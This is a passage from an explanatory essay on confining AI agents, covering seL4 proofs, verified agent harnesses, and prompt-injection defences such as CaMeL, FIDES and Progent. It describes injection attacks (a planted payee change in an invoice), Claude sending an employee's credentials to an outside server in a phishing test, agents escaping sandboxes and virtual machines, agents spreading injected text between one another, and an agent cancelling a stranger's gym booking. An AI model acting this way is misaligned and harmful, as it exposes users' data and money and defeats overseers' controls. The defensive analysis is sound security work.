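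The limiter also has to run on time. Giving it a higher priority than the planner may not be enough, because other programs may need to interrupt it. A network driver, for example, loses packets if it waits too long, but a faulty driver with a high priority could keep the processor to itself. The mixed-criticality version of seL4 prevents this with a capability for processor time, which has a budget *C* and a period *T* and lets its holder run for at most *C* in every *T*. In Heiser's example, a driver with a budget of 2 microseconds and a period of 10 microseconds can never use more than a fifth of the processor.

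Calls to the kernel also take time. Researchers once had a proven upper limit on how long each call could take, but *Resurrecting seL4's WCET Analysis* (Sillitoe, 2026) reports that the analysis behind that limit had become unusable by about 2017 and describes work to restore it on 64-bit RISC-V.

The two partitions also share the target position. Heiser (2026), in *MCS Safety*, describes a similar arrangement, in which a critical control loop reads waypoints that a less critical component updates. Both components call a small server that stores the waypoints and runs on the caller's time budget. If the planner's budget ran out halfway through an update, the limiter might have to wait for the server. The kernel can signal that the budget has run out, and the system can then cancel the update or allow a little extra time to finish it, though Heiser would rather prevent the budget from running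 out during an update.

The kernel's proofs don't show that the limiter calculates correctly, so the limiter needs its own proof. That should be much easier than the kernel's because the program is small and does one task. Heiser reports that early trials with automated tools look promising for components of a few hundred lines. The proof would still depend on physical facts, such as whether the beams are far enough from a fast-moving arm for it to slow down in time when someone breaks one. A camera or an AI accelerator with direct memory access could also overwrite the limiter's memory, and Trustworthy Systems states that the kernel proofs assume such devices are absent or don't misbehave.

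This arm is only an illustration, but people who build on seL4 recommend similar designs. In the summit abstracts, Ihor Kuz of Kry10, which sells an operating system based on seL4, describes a safety manual that separates the software running a machine from the software that stops it when a person comes too near. UNSW, where Heiser works, advertises a simple robot of this kind as a student project, *LionsOS-based robot demonstrating hard real-time capabilities*, so the design is probably not yet routine.

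### Proving the harness itself

A kernel can keep the invoice agent out of the bank's partition, but it doesn't track invoices or daily totals, so rules about them belong in the harness. In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) set out to prove that an agent framework, which is a reusable harness, enforces its rules whatever the model does. They describe their work as the first formal verification of such a framework by deductive proof.

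Moon and Varshney's aim is close to that of the guaranteed safe AI programme, which David Dalrymple, Yoshua Bengio and others proposed in 2024. Moon and Varshney try to reduce the expert labour that formal proofs require, a bottleneck they credit that programme with identifying.

The rules and the harness's main loop are written in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. The call to the model is represented by a procedure without a body. Its declaration specifies only that it returns a value of the type Action, which lists the actions the harness accepts and their arguments. Dafny must therefore prove that the harness obeys the rules for every possible value of that type. The proof does not depend on the model's training, ability or intentions.

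Formally, the harness is a state machine. In state *h*, it receives an action *a* from the model, produces an event *e* (an effect on the outside world), and moves to state *h*′. A refused action produces an event with no effect. The policy Π(*h*, *a*, *e*, *h*′) is true when a step is acceptable. For the invoice agent, Π could require that if *e* is a payment of *p* euros, the supplier is on the approved list, *p* ≤ 5,000, and the day's total in *h* plus *p* is at most 20,000. Π should also require that the total in *h*′ includes the payment, because otherwise the daily cap would never take effect.

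Proving this directly about a detailed harness would be awkward. Moon and Varshney therefore write a simpler machine as a specification, with states *m*, events *f* and its own policy *P*. One relation states which specification states correspond to which harness states, and another does the same for events. The harness refines the specification if three conditions hold:

- R1: the two starting states correspond.
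- R2: whenever *m* and *h* correspond and the harness takes a step on action *a*, the specification can take a step on the same action, with a corresponding event, to a state that corresponds to the harness's new state.
- R3: if the specification's step satisfies *P*, the matching step of the harness satisfies Π.

The theorem then states that if the specification satisfies *P* at every step for every sequence of actions, and the harness refines the specification, the harness satisfies Π at every step with any model. The proof starts with an arbitrary run of the harness. R1 lets the specification start in a corresponding state, and R2 lets it follow the run one step at a time with the same actions. Each of the specification's steps satisfies *P* because *P* holds for every sequence of actions, so by R3 the harness's corresponding steps satisfy Π.

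Moon and Varshney applied this to PocketFlow, a framework of about 100 lines whose interface has four kinds of action. They proved that it reads only paths under a chosen folder, calls only tools on an approved list, and stops after a set number of steps. Dafny then translated the verified program into Python. The Python version permitted only the allowed actions in tests that also included forbidden ones.

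These rules are modest. The policy for PocketFlow checks which tool the agent calls but not the amount, so an approved payment tool could still pay any sum. The theorem allows policies about arguments and running totals, but someone would have to write one and prove it. The folder rule checks only the text of a path, and the operating system, which the proof doesn't cover, decides which file that text refers to.

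Language models wrote most of the formal material. In Moon and Varshney's pipeline, two of Anthropic's Claude models read a framework's code, draft the specification and repair failed proofs, and Dafny checks whether the proofs are valid. Dafny took 1.2 to 2.5 seconds to check each path through the program. These results are encouraging compared with the 11 person-years that seL4 took, though PocketFlow is a tiny fraction of seL4's size.

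The pipeline normally hides the code from the model that writes the safety rules, because a model that has seen the code might write a specification that merely repeats what the code does. The researchers also ran the pipeline without this restriction, on an agent that looks up documents from an approved list. Their template for the rules had a field for tool calls but none for documents. Because of this mismatch, the model that could see the code left the record of tool calls empty. With no recorded calls, the rule that every recorded call must be on the approved list was trivially true. When the code was hidden, the model recorded document reads as tool calls, and the rule did restrict them. Dafny had accepted the proof of the rule that protected nothing, and so had three further checks designed to catch empty or weak specifications, so someone has to read the specification even when a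 computer has checked the proof.

The guarantee also requires every outside effect available to the agent to pass through the checked interface, a condition Moon and Varshney call effect exclusivity. If the agent can open a network connection some other way, the theorem still holds for the interface but doesn't cover that connection. A shell tool causes a similar problem inside the interface, because one permitted command can have many effects that the policy doesn't describe. Moon and Varshney accept that the guarantee weakens as the interface gets broader.

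They recommend running a sandbox underneath to block other routes. Most sandboxes rely on the Linux kernel. They cite Copy Fail, a flaw disclosed in April 2026 that had been in Linux for nearly a decade and could give an ordinary program full control of the machine. A separation kernel would be a stronger base. The agent's own code could run in a partition whose only outside channel leads to the verified harness, so effect exclusivity would follow largely from the configuration and the kernel's proofs. The harness's partition would still contain some unproved code, including the Python runtime and the parser that turns the model's text into typed actions.

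## The case for checking each tool call against rules and the origin of its data

The supplier objects protect the invoice agent because the company has a short list of suppliers and knows their account numbers in advance. Developers can't divide every tool that way. An agent that answers customers has to write to addresses nobody listed beforehand, and the mail tool that sends a reply can also send the customer database to a stranger. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) compares two tasks. An agent needs the mail tool to email Alice an update, but not to summarise unread messages, and an injection in one of those messages could make the agent use it to send data out. A permission broad enough for every task is therefore too broad for summarising messages.

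*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that a sandbox has the same weakness. Once the sandbox permits outgoing mail, an injection can make the agent send secrets in an email that looks ordinary. People who take this view want ordinary code to check the arguments of every call, as the payment object does when it compares an amount with the cap. Many also want that code to use a record of where each argument came from. Without one, it can't distinguish an account number that the finance manager typed from one that a stranger emailed, because both are strings of digits.

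### Two models and a controller

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposes a way for an assistant to read hostile text without obeying it. The design uses two language models and a controller, which is ordinary software that passes work between them. The privileged model takes the user's requests and can use tools. The quarantined model reads emails and web pages but has no tools, and it is treated as if it could start acting against the user at any moment.

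Suppose the user asks for a summary of the latest email. The privileged model sends the controller a command to fetch the email and store it as `VAR1`. Its next command is to summarize `VAR1`, so the controller gives the email's text to the quarantined model and stores the output as `VAR2`. The privileged model then sends a command to show `VAR2` to the user. This model, which has the tools, receives the variable names but not their contents, so an instruction hidden in the email never reaches it. Willison allows one exception. If the quarantined model sorts a message into one of a few fixed categories, the controller can confirm that the output is one of them and pass it to the privileged model.

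Willison called this solution "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a single carelessly designed feature that lets quarantined text through would undo the protection. An attacker could also use the displayed text to persuade the user to copy something and paste it elsewhere.

In *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), researchers at Google DeepMind described another flaw, which Willison had not noticed. The pattern protects the choice of actions but not the data they use. In the paper's example, a user asks the assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The privileged model correctly plans to find the notes, extract the address and the document's name, fetch the document, and send it. But the quarantined model extracts the address, and text planted in the notes can make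 it return an attacker's address instead. Every step then runs as planned, and the document goes to the attacker.

### How CaMeL carries out a request

The DeepMind researchers propose CaMeL, short for "capabilities for machine learning", as a remedy. It keeps the two models and replaces the controller with an interpreter that tracks data. Willison (2025) explains it in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* using a request to find Bob's address in the last email and remind him about tomorrow's meeting.

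The privileged model first turns the request into a short program in a restricted form of Python. It receives only the user's words, so nothing in the email can influence the program. The program fetches the email, then has the quarantined model extract Bob's address from it, accepting only output in the form of an email address. It then sends the reminder to that address.

The interpreter then runs the program and makes the tool calls itself. It tags each value with its sources and the people who may read it. A value computed from other values inherits their tags, so the address extracted from the outside email is also tagged as coming from outside. An injection can change which address the quarantined model returns, but it can't change the tag.

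Just before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes these policies as Python functions that receive the requested call, its arguments and their tags, and return a decision to allow or deny the call, with a reason. In Willison's example, the policy always lets the program fetch mail but lets it send mail only to a trusted recipient. If the user's settings list Bob's address as trusted, the program sends the reminder. Otherwise the system can ask the user. The tag for permitted readers covers cases where the address is genuine but its owner has no right to see the document.

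The privileged model never receives what the tools return, so the company that runs it doesn't see the user's emails. A smaller quarantined model could run on the user's own computer. But the privileged model also has to write the program before anyone has read the data. The program can contain an "if", but the model can't add a new step in response to an unexpected message. CaMeL is therefore poorly suited to a request such as "do whatever Alice's email asks".

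CaMeL also checks a call only when the program reaches it, so a plan that breaks a rule at its last step has already spent time and money on the earlier steps. CaMeLoT examines the program before any tool runs. It translates the program into states and transitions, then uses a model checker, software that searches every possible path, to look for violations. A rule can set an order, such as requiring the response team's approval before anyone cuts a computer off from the network. A rule can also require that something eventually happen, such as the agent closing every incident ticket it opens. If a path breaks a rule, the checker returns that path and the privileged model tries to repair the program. CaMeLoT treats a loop as if it could stop after any number of rounds, so it sometimes rejects safe programs. CaMeL still checks facts that appear only during the run, such as the actual account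 number.

The CaMeL paper does not prove that the system's tags always follow the data correctly. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) defines a small programming language for agents in which every value carries a label. It proves, with the proof checker Lean, that secret inputs can't affect public results and untrusted inputs can't affect trusted ones. The one exception is that these inputs can affect whether the program finishes. The theorem covers code that the model writes during the run, and the language's interpreter is the harness that calls the model. A program can relabel an untrusted value as trusted only through one explicit operation, which a reviewer can search for.

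### Two meanings of "capability"

CaMeL's designers use the word "capabilities" for tags that are attached to data and can only restrict what a program does with that data. In Miller's older sense, which Narisetty and colleagues also describe, a capability is an unforgeable reference that lets the program holding it do something it otherwise couldn't. CaMeL's interpreter can reach every tool in the system, so the policies alone decide which calls go through.

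Both ideas address the confused deputy problem. With tags like CaMeL's, customers of Hardy's compiler could have kept typing file names. The system would have recorded that "BILL" came from a customer, and a policy could have stopped the compiler from using its own licence to write to that file.

### Labels for trust and secrecy

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a similar system from Microsoft, along with a formal model. Information-flow control means labelling data by origin or secrecy and restricting where labelled data may go. FIDES gives each piece of data an integrity label, trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label, which can be the set of people who may read it. When the agent combines data, the result is trusted only if all the inputs are trusted, and only people who may read all the inputs may read the result.

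Microsoft's *Information-flow control* illustrates the second label with an assistant that answers Alex's mail. Priya has sent Alex a preview of the quarterly sales figures, and Marco, who isn't supposed to know them yet, has written to ask about them. Once the agent has read both emails, the permitted readers of anything it writes are

{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex},

so it can't send Marco a reply without asking. If Priya had copied Marco in, the result would have been {Alex, Marco} and the reply could have gone out. This example involves no attacker, because the agent might have leaked the figures simply by trying to be helpful.

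FIDES has two basic rules for tool calls:

- The agent may take a consequential action only if it chose the action in a trusted context and the arguments that matter are trusted.
- The agent may send data with permitted readers *S* to recipients *R* only if *R* ⊆ *S*.

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) requires the first rule for tools with consequences but accepts either rule for tools that send data out. A user can then deliberately share a secret, but an injection can't make the agent share one with anyone not permitted to read it.

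The first rule is very restrictive for an ordinary agent, because once the model has read one untrusted email, its whole context is untrusted and it can take no further consequential action. FIDES therefore hides untrusted data in variables, as Willison's controller does, but leaves trusted data visible. In an email, it might show the date and hide the body. The model can pass a variable to a tool or have a quarantined model answer a question about it. Unlike CaMeL's privileged model, the model in FIDES plans one step at a time and can open a variable, which makes its context untrusted.

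An agent can compromise between opening a variable and leaving it closed. Costa and colleagues describe an agent that has to check the mailbox for a meeting request and add any meeting to the calendar. It asks the quarantined model whether there is a request and accepts only a yes or a no. That answer is a single bit, too little to hold an instruction, so a policy can let the agent act on it. The agent then has the quarantined model put the meeting details into another variable and passes that to the calendar tool. A hostile email could still cause a false yes and put a bogus meeting in the calendar, but it couldn't make the agent do anything else.

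Kolluri and colleagues argue that labels also mean people have to make fewer decisions. Many agents ask for approval before every consequential action, whereas a system with labels has to ask only when it can't show that a call complies with the rules. A person can also endorse data instead of approving each action. If a harmless email lists ten jobs, endorsing it once lets the agent do all ten without asking again. Each endorsement matters more, though, because an injection that the person overlooks can then influence everything the agent does next.

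Microsoft added FIDES to its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents, as an experimental feature in May 2026. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) describes an agent that sorts bug reports in a public code repository. One report contains a hidden request to read a file of passwords and post it as a comment. The agent is allowed to read the file, but the file's contents are labelled "private" and the comment tool accepts only public data, so the framework blocks the comment or asks a person. This protection depends on correct labels. If nobody has labelled a tool, the framework treats data from it as trusted and public.

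### Rules about arguments

Progent checks the values in a call but doesn't track where they came from. Its policy is a list of rules. Each rule names a tool, allows or forbids calls to it, and sets conditions on the arguments, such as a maximum, a list of permitted values or a text pattern. Progent applies the rules that forbid calls before those that allow them, and blocks any call that matches no rule. By default, the agent receives a message explaining the refusal, so it can try something else.

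In Shi and colleagues' main example, a user tells an agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice. At first the policy allows only a search for that email. In the email, Alice asks for a summary of recent messages to be posted to the user's account on the chat service Slack, so the agent needs more tools. A language model drafts the first policy from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. The model may read hostile text while doing this, so Progent doesn't rely on its judgment about whether a change is safe.

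Let *A*(*P*) be the set of all calls that policy *P* allows. Progent applies a new policy *P*′ automatically only if

*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*),

which means that the new policy allows nothing the old one refused. A solver, a program that decides logical formulas, checks this for every possible argument. Limiting Slack messages to the user's own account passes the test. Adding the mail tool because an injected message asked for it fails, and the change then needs approval.

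An attacker therefore can't widen the agent's permissions unnoticed, but the strength of this protection depends on how expansions are approved. Progent can refuse every expansion, ask a person or accept them all. Shi and colleagues accepted every expansion in their main tests, to imitate a careless user, so the policy model had to resist the injections. An organisation can also write fixed rules, and no later change can permit a call that they forbid.

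### Gateways sold by cloud providers

Cloud companies sell checks on tool-call arguments as a service. Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers one in AgentCore, its platform for running agents. Tool calls pass through a gateway, which checks each one against rules written in the Cedar language. Brooker explains that the agent can't bypass the gateway because its runtime environment blocks network traffic to anywhere else. This block meets Anderson's requirement that a check must always be invoked. The launch notice, AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026), emphasises that security staff can change the rules without changing the agent's code.

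AWS has an interest in selling gateways, but its argument for them in *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* is reasonable. Developers can put checks inside each tool, where they are harder to bypass than a prompt, but rules scattered across dozens of tools are hard to audit. AWS's *Secure agent tool usage* also warns against the common mistake of validating arguments that come from users but not those that the model generates.

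Like Progent, Cedar refuses any request that no rule permits, and a rule that forbids a request overrides one that permits it. Brooker's refund rule is written in Cedar, and AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* explains that such a rule can test both the arguments of a call and the user's login token. The model supplies the amount of a refund, but it can't alter the user's name, which comes from the token. This is a much coarser record of origin than CaMeL's, because the gateway can't determine whether the model took the amount from the user's request or from a stranger's email.

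Because Cedar has no loops and stores nothing between requests, AWS can translate the rules into formulas and analyse them. The analysis can find a rule that never permits anything, perhaps because it requires a customer to have both gold and platinum status, and can show whether an edit would permit more than before. But since Cedar stores nothing, another component would have to keep the invoice agent's running total for the day.

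### An invoice with a new account number

Suppose the finance manager asks the invoice agent to pay today's invoice from Harbour Paper, an approved supplier. The amount, €1,800, is correct, but someone has added a note to say that the supplier has changed banks and to ask the reader to add a new payee and send the money there.

Under CaMeL, the privileged model might write this program:

```
invoice = find_invoice("Harbour Paper")
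details = ask_quarantined_model("Get the account and amount", invoice)
send_money(recipient=details.account, amount=details.amount)
```

The privileged model never reads the note, so the program has no step for adding a payee. The quarantined model reads it and returns the new account number, which the interpreter tags as coming from an outside email. When the program reaches `send_money`, the policy requires the recipient's account number to come from the manager or the company's supplier list. The tag shows that it came from neither, so the interpreter refuses the payment or asks the manager, even if neither model detected anything wrong.

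This program would fail on a genuine invoice too, because it always takes the account number from the invoice. A better program would look up "Harbour Paper" in the supplier list. The manager typed that name, so the number depends only on trusted sources. The money goes to the old account, and the note has no effect. But if the manager says only "pay today's invoices", the supplier's name has to come from the invoice. Costa and colleagues combine labels cautiously, so a number looked up with an untrusted name is also untrusted, even if the list is sound. The policy then has to check whether the account is on the list, wherever the number came from. A forged invoice could still determine which approved supplier gets the money.

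The agent has to take the amount from the invoice in any case. One of CaMeLoT's sample rules forbids a payment if untrusted data has influenced the recipient or the amount, so it would stop this agent from paying any amount it had read in an email. A more practical rule would accept an untrusted amount if it matches the purchase order and is no more than €5,000.

With a Progent-style rule, the agent reads the invoice itself and may well believe the note. Suppose the company's only rule for changing payees or moving money allows `send_money` when the recipient is an approved account and the amount is at most €5,000. The agent tries to add the payee, and Progent blocks the call because no rule allows that tool. It then tries to send €1,800 to the new account, and Progent blocks that too because the account isn't on the list. If the model that updates the policy also believes the note and proposes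 adding the account, the solver finds that the change would allow new payments, and Progent asks for approval. The outcome then depends on whether the manager checks with Harbour Paper before agreeing.

The rule works because somebody listed the approved accounts in it. A model that drafts the policy from a request to pay a bill can't do this, because the request doesn't include the account number. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) ran the automatic version of Progent on simulated banking tasks, and two requests of this kind accounted for 12 of the 16 successful attacks. Their own system turns an organisation's written policy into fixed rules, one of which permits payments only to accounts the user has named or that appear in the transaction history. It blocked every payment to the attacker's account in those tasks, but in one of them it also blocked the genuine payment, because the real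 account number appeared only in the bill.

*Agent-Sentry* (2026) describes a similar legitimate case, in which a user asks an agent to pay the electricity bill in a file. The account number and amount come from the file, as they would in an attack. Agent-Sentry also checks whether the file contains instructions addressed to the AI and whether the payment matches the bill. These checks would catch the note in the Harbour Paper invoice, but not a forged bill that prints the attacker's account number in the usual place, because that bill contains no instructions and the payment matches it. To detect the forgery, the system needs information from outside the file, such as an account number that someone has already confirmed with the supplier.

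## The case that an outer boundary is not enough

Suppose an approved supplier bills the company for paper it never delivered. If the invoice matches a purchase order and is for less than €5,000, every check described so far lets the invoice agent pay it. The caps limit how much the company can lose, but it will still lose money unless the model or a person notices something odd.

Many people who build and study agents therefore think a boundary is necessary but not enough. Some want to add other defences inside it. Others doubt that it will hold as models become more capable, or that an agent can stay behind it and still be useful.

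### Limiting the damage and lowering the odds

Anthropic argues for layers of defense in its May 2026 account of how it contains Claude. It divides the risk into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. Training and classifiers (models that judge a text or an action before it goes through) make failures less likely, and the boundary caps the damage.

The invoice agent might need both the caps and a better-trained model. To take invented figures, suppose 200 false invoices for €5,000 each arrive in a year. If the model pays one in ten, the company loses €100,000, and if better training cuts that to one in a hundred, it loses €10,000. But a single mistake could still empty the account if there were no caps. If the model paid every invoice, an attacker who sent enough of them could take €20,000 a day even with the caps, or €7.3 million a year.

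Anthropic lists three sources of harm: a user who asks for something harmful, a model that does something nobody asked for, and an outsider who attacks the agent. A boundary works the same way against all three because it doesn't depend on why the agent acts. Model-side defences do, and their results vary. Claude Code, the company's coding agent, has an "auto mode" in which a classifier approves or blocks commands, because people asked to approve many requests stop reading them. The classifier catches about 83 per cent of overeager actions, in which the agent does more than the user wanted, and blocks about 0.4 per cent of harmless commands.

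Multiplying the 17 per cent that get through by the low success rates Anthropic reports for prompt injection would not show that almost nothing passes both defences. The figures come from tests of different failures, and such rates multiply only if the layers fail independently. Text that deceives one language model may well deceive another. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, raised a related concern in October 2026, when he warned against relying on "nested black boxes" and called for contained systems with limits that people can test (Sabin, 2026, *Forget the sandbox*).

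One layer of defence can also block another. Willison describes an August 2026 attack on auto mode that, according to the security researcher Johann Rehberger, worked 80 per cent of the time. In a few runs Claude detected the malicious program and issued a command to stop it, but auto mode blocked the command. Rehberger recommends running unattended agents in a sandbox, and Willison agrees.

### The phishing exercise

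In February 2026 one of Anthropic's researchers tested what happens when the harmful instruction comes from the agent's own user. The researcher emailed an employee a prompt to paste into Claude Code, as if asking a colleague for help. Most of the prompt was routine setup work, but one step was to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside server. The employee ran the prompt. In 25 repeated runs, Claude sent the credentials 24 times.

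Anthropic explains that its model-side defences check actions against what the user wants, so they could not catch a request the user had entered. It concludes that only the environment could have stopped the theft, by blocking the outgoing connection and keeping the credentials out of the agent's reach.

The exercise used one prompt, so 96 per cent is not a general failure rate. Anthropic also claims that a human contractor with the same instructions would have done the same thing, which seems too generous. A careful contractor might ask why a set-up task involves sending passwords to an unknown server, and training could teach a model to ask too. But a better-disguised request might still fool either of them, while blocking the connection would stop the passwords from reaching the server regardless of the disguise.

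Anthropic doesn't conclude that the boundary is enough by itself. An agent controlled by an attacker could still damage everything in the folder its user shared with it, and data has left one of the company's sandboxes through an address that the sandbox had to allow. Material that the boundary lets in can also be dangerous. A remote tool can change after someone has approved it, and a trusted tool can return text that a stranger wrote. Anthropic therefore recommends inspecting tool results before the model reads them. If a hostile result gets through and the agent sends out data, the log shows only a successful, authorised call.

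### How growing ability weakens a boundary

Ordinary software has flaws, and a more able model can find more of them. As a simple illustration, suppose a boundary has *n* flaws that would each let the agent out, and the model finds each one with probability *q*, independently of the others. The boundary holds only if the model finds none of them, which has probability

(1 − *q*)ⁿ.

With 50 flaws and *q* at 1 per cent, the boundary holds about 61 per cent of the time. If a later model raises *q* to 5 per cent, the same boundary holds only about 8 per cent of the time. Real flaws aren't independent, and defenders can use the same models to find and repair them, but the calculation shows why a sandbox that contained last year's model may not contain a more capable one.

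This argument gained some force in 2026, when an OpenAI model built for security work escaped from a standard virtual machine (software that imitates a separate computer). *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (Trail of Bits, 2026) explains that such a machine has "simply too much attack surface", meaning code that the agent can reach and that might contain a flaw. Schneier (2026) added "It won't work" after quoting that passage in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*.

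A more able model may also look harder for a way out. Anthropic observes that such models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding routes to a goal that nobody thought to forbid. The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, compares an agent to an insider threat, such as an employee who already has access to a company's secrets and code (CoSAI, 2026). The comparison describes the agent's access and ability, not its intentions. A persistent agent may try to get past a boundary simply because it blocks the task.

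Not all of the evidence supports this. CoSAI also describes a test of nine leading models against a hardened sandbox. Newer generations tried the standard attacks more thoroughly but missed a gap that other models had found. CoSAI suggests that safety training may suppress some of this behaviour. That would be a reason to train models well, but not to rely on training alone, because anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train the restraint out of it.

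*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports, based on more than two dozen sources, that many employees of the two companies no longer believe their most powerful internal models can be released safely. It also reports that both companies have had difficulty containing or controlling such models in internal tests. Some insiders think the problem is fixable, while others want training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe and that it may slow down or hold models back.

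These employees know things about unreleased models that outsiders don't, so their doubts deserve weight, even though outsiders can't check them. But those doubts bear more on whether to build or release a model than on which kind of boundary to use. A model that strains an ordinary sandbox may still be unable to get out of a partition on a verified kernel.

### A useful agent has to affect something

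Even with a perfect boundary, a powerful AI might persuade its keepers to let it out. Before companies gave agents email accounts, people in AI safety were already discussing this as one worry about "boxing", which means keeping such an AI cut off from the world.

In the early 2020s some participants in this debate proposed training an AI only on mathematics and abstract science, so that it would learn nothing about people. It would run without a clock, a network connection or a source of randomness, to keep out other information. Critics replied that this AI could do little of what people wanted. For example, an AI would need to know how existing factories work and negotiate with suppliers to get a faster processor designed and built. Anyone who isolated an AI this way would also have to compete with people who didn't.

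Companies have given agents more access as models have improved. Anthropic writes that a year earlier it would have refused outright to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, and that such access is now routine because it makes developers more productive. Better training made failures less likely, but the possible damage from each one grew. One exception came in April 2026, when Anthropic decided not to ship Claude Mythos Preview because it judged the possible damage too great. Still, the owner of an invoice agent that has paid a thousand bills correctly will be tempted to raise its caps, and no enforcement layer can prevent that if the owner is allowed to change them.

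An agent can also do harm with access it needs for its job. In CoSAI's example, a consumer's agent was supposed to book a gym class but cancelled a stranger's reservation, without ever leaving its sandbox. The gym's system checked which operations the agent could call but not whose reservation it was cancelling. CoSAI therefore treats containment (what an agent can reach) and authority (what it may do there) as separate problems. The example supports object-capability design, which would have given the agent a reference only to its own user's booking.

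A harder case involves several agents, each behind its own boundary. In *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, Green (2026) points out that agents in separate sandboxes left one another instructions in a shared store of software packages, which changed what the recipients did. Green sees in this both parts of a worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine. One part is text that takes over the agent that reads it, and the other is an agent that passes the text on. The text could also spread through email and shared documents. OpenAI has published evidence that models will spread such text, although Green knew of no case outside tests.

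Anthropic encountered a minor case of this after its phishing exercise. Staff posted the working prompt in an internal chat channel to discuss it, then someone remembered that some of the company's agents read that chat. Staff added a marker to the thread so they would notice if an agent picked up its contents.

A boundary around each agent can't prevent this kind of spread if the agents are supposed to exchange messages. Labels like those in FIDES could limit what the recipient does with the text, but a mail agent must be able to answer strangers, and its answer could pass the text on.

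### Two replies in defence of confinement

Some people think the escapes of 2026 show that confinement is easier than many had feared. The essay *on the loose* points out that the OpenAI agents that broke into the company Hugging Face never moved their own weights, the numbers that make up the model, off OpenAI's computers, so as a last resort somebody could have found those computers and cut the power. The security specialist Thomas Ptacek, whom Willison also quotes, thinks an openly available model from 2025 could have managed a similar escape, and that the event surprised people only because they assumed OpenAI had more secure sandboxes. Another essay, *ai safety vs security*, suggests that the escapes may show how the leading laboratories think about security.

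If Ptacek is right, these escapes are weak evidence that good boundaries fail, but many companies presumably have sandboxes no better than OpenAI's. Cutting the power only helps if someone decides to do it. According to Green, an OpenAI team saw an agent posting messages to other agents in late May but acted only in early July, after the traffic had crashed a server. Switching off the invoice agent also wouldn't recover the money it had already paid.

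The other reply is that because capable models find flaws, a boundary should have fewer of them. By the formula above, a boundary with two flaws instead of 50 holds about 90 per cent of the time against the model with *q* at 5 per cent. With no flaws, it holds whatever *q* is. As a step in this direction, Trail of Bits recommends Firecracker, a virtual-machine program whose designers kept the attack surface small. The same OpenAI model froze the host computer but didn't escape Firecracker in the time it had.

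That result supports a smaller boundary but not specifically a proved one, since Firecracker's advantage in the test came from its design. The case for proof rests on theorems such as seL4's, which hold however good the model is, but a better model can still look for errors in their assumptions. Anthropic's experience suggests that some of those errors may be in custom code, since its widely used isolation software held up while a network filter it had written itself failed. A company that runs its payment agent on a verified kernel would probably also have to write some of the surrounding code itself.

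### Where the positions part

Almost everyone in this dispute wants both hard limits and training. They disagree about how much we can rely on the limits, which depends on four questions.

- How much of the machine do the proofs cover? If an agent can attack the parts they leave out, such as the start-up code, the argument from growing ability applies there.
- What harm can pass through the permitted channels? Designers of capability systems try to narrow each channel to a few kinds of message. Their critics doubt that a channel can be narrow enough to be safe and wide enough for useful work.
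- Which limits can people write as rules? A program can compare a payment with €5,000, but it can't tell from the invoice whether the paper arrived. People who favour layers leave such judgments to the model and accept that it will sometimes be wrong.
- What do the limits cost? Strict limits take effort to build and can block legitimate work. If they block too much, owners will loosen them, as the critics of boxing predicted.

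## Do the proofs cover the machine that runs the agent?

All of seL4's theorems are conditional. If *A*₁ to *A*₇ are the assumptions and *G* is a guarantee, such as "no program can change data without authorization", then the researchers have proved

*A*₁ ∧ *A*₂ ∧ … ∧ *A*₇ ⇒ *G*.

If one assumption is false on a particular machine, the theorem is still true but the guarantee may fail there. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* gives seven:

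- **Assembly code:** about 340 lines on Arm, mostly for entering and leaving the kernel and for operating hardware directly, are correct.
- **Hardware:** the processor and memory work as the formal model predicts, and nobody has tampered with them.
- **Cache management:** the processor keeps copies of recently used memory and address translations in caches. The kernel handles these correctly, and they don't affect its behaviour.
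- **Start-up:** about 1,200 lines of code load the kernel and put it into a correct initial state.
- **Virtual memory:** the hardware that keeps programs apart also affects how the kernel reads its own memory. The researchers worked out by hand which conditions make this safe and then proved them, but the proof checker can't detect a condition they forgot.
- **Devices:** no device with direct memory access overwrites the kernel. Someone therefore has to verify the drivers of such devices.
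- **Information channels:** the model includes every route by which information can travel. The project adds, "We know this not to be the case." Only the confidentiality theorem needs this assumption.

The theorems also apply only to particular builds of the kernel. According to a 2025 list of caveats from seL4, changing a build setting breaks the proofs, with a few exceptions. Andronick's *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?* rejects three common inferences: that anyone who downloads seL4 has a verified kernel, that a system built on a verified kernel isolates its parts, and that "verified" means free of bugs. Andronick runs Proofcraft, which does the proofs.

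### The flaws fixed in 2026

seL4 (2026) lists three security fixes in version 16.0.0, released in July. Two of the flaws also affected verified configurations.

One bug could crash the kernel on 32-bit Arm during cache maintenance. The bug was in every earlier version, and the project rated it critical. The functional correctness theorem should rule out crashes, but its proof assumes that cache operations work. To cause the crash, a program needed certain rights over memory. The project's two toolkits for building fixed systems don't give components those rights, so a robot arm built with either would not have been exposed.

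The other was a register leak on Arm kernels that run virtual machines. When the kernel switched between programs, it failed to keep one processor register separate, so one guest operating system could overwrite a value that another was about to read. The project rated the bug medium severity. The integrity theorem for 64-bit Arm was still true, because it assumed that the kernel switches registers correctly, but that assumption was false on the real machine.

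The third flaw was on x86 processors, in virtualization code that nobody has verified. A malicious virtual machine, working with the program that supervises it, could run its own code with the kernel's privileges and so bypass any limit the kernel enforces.

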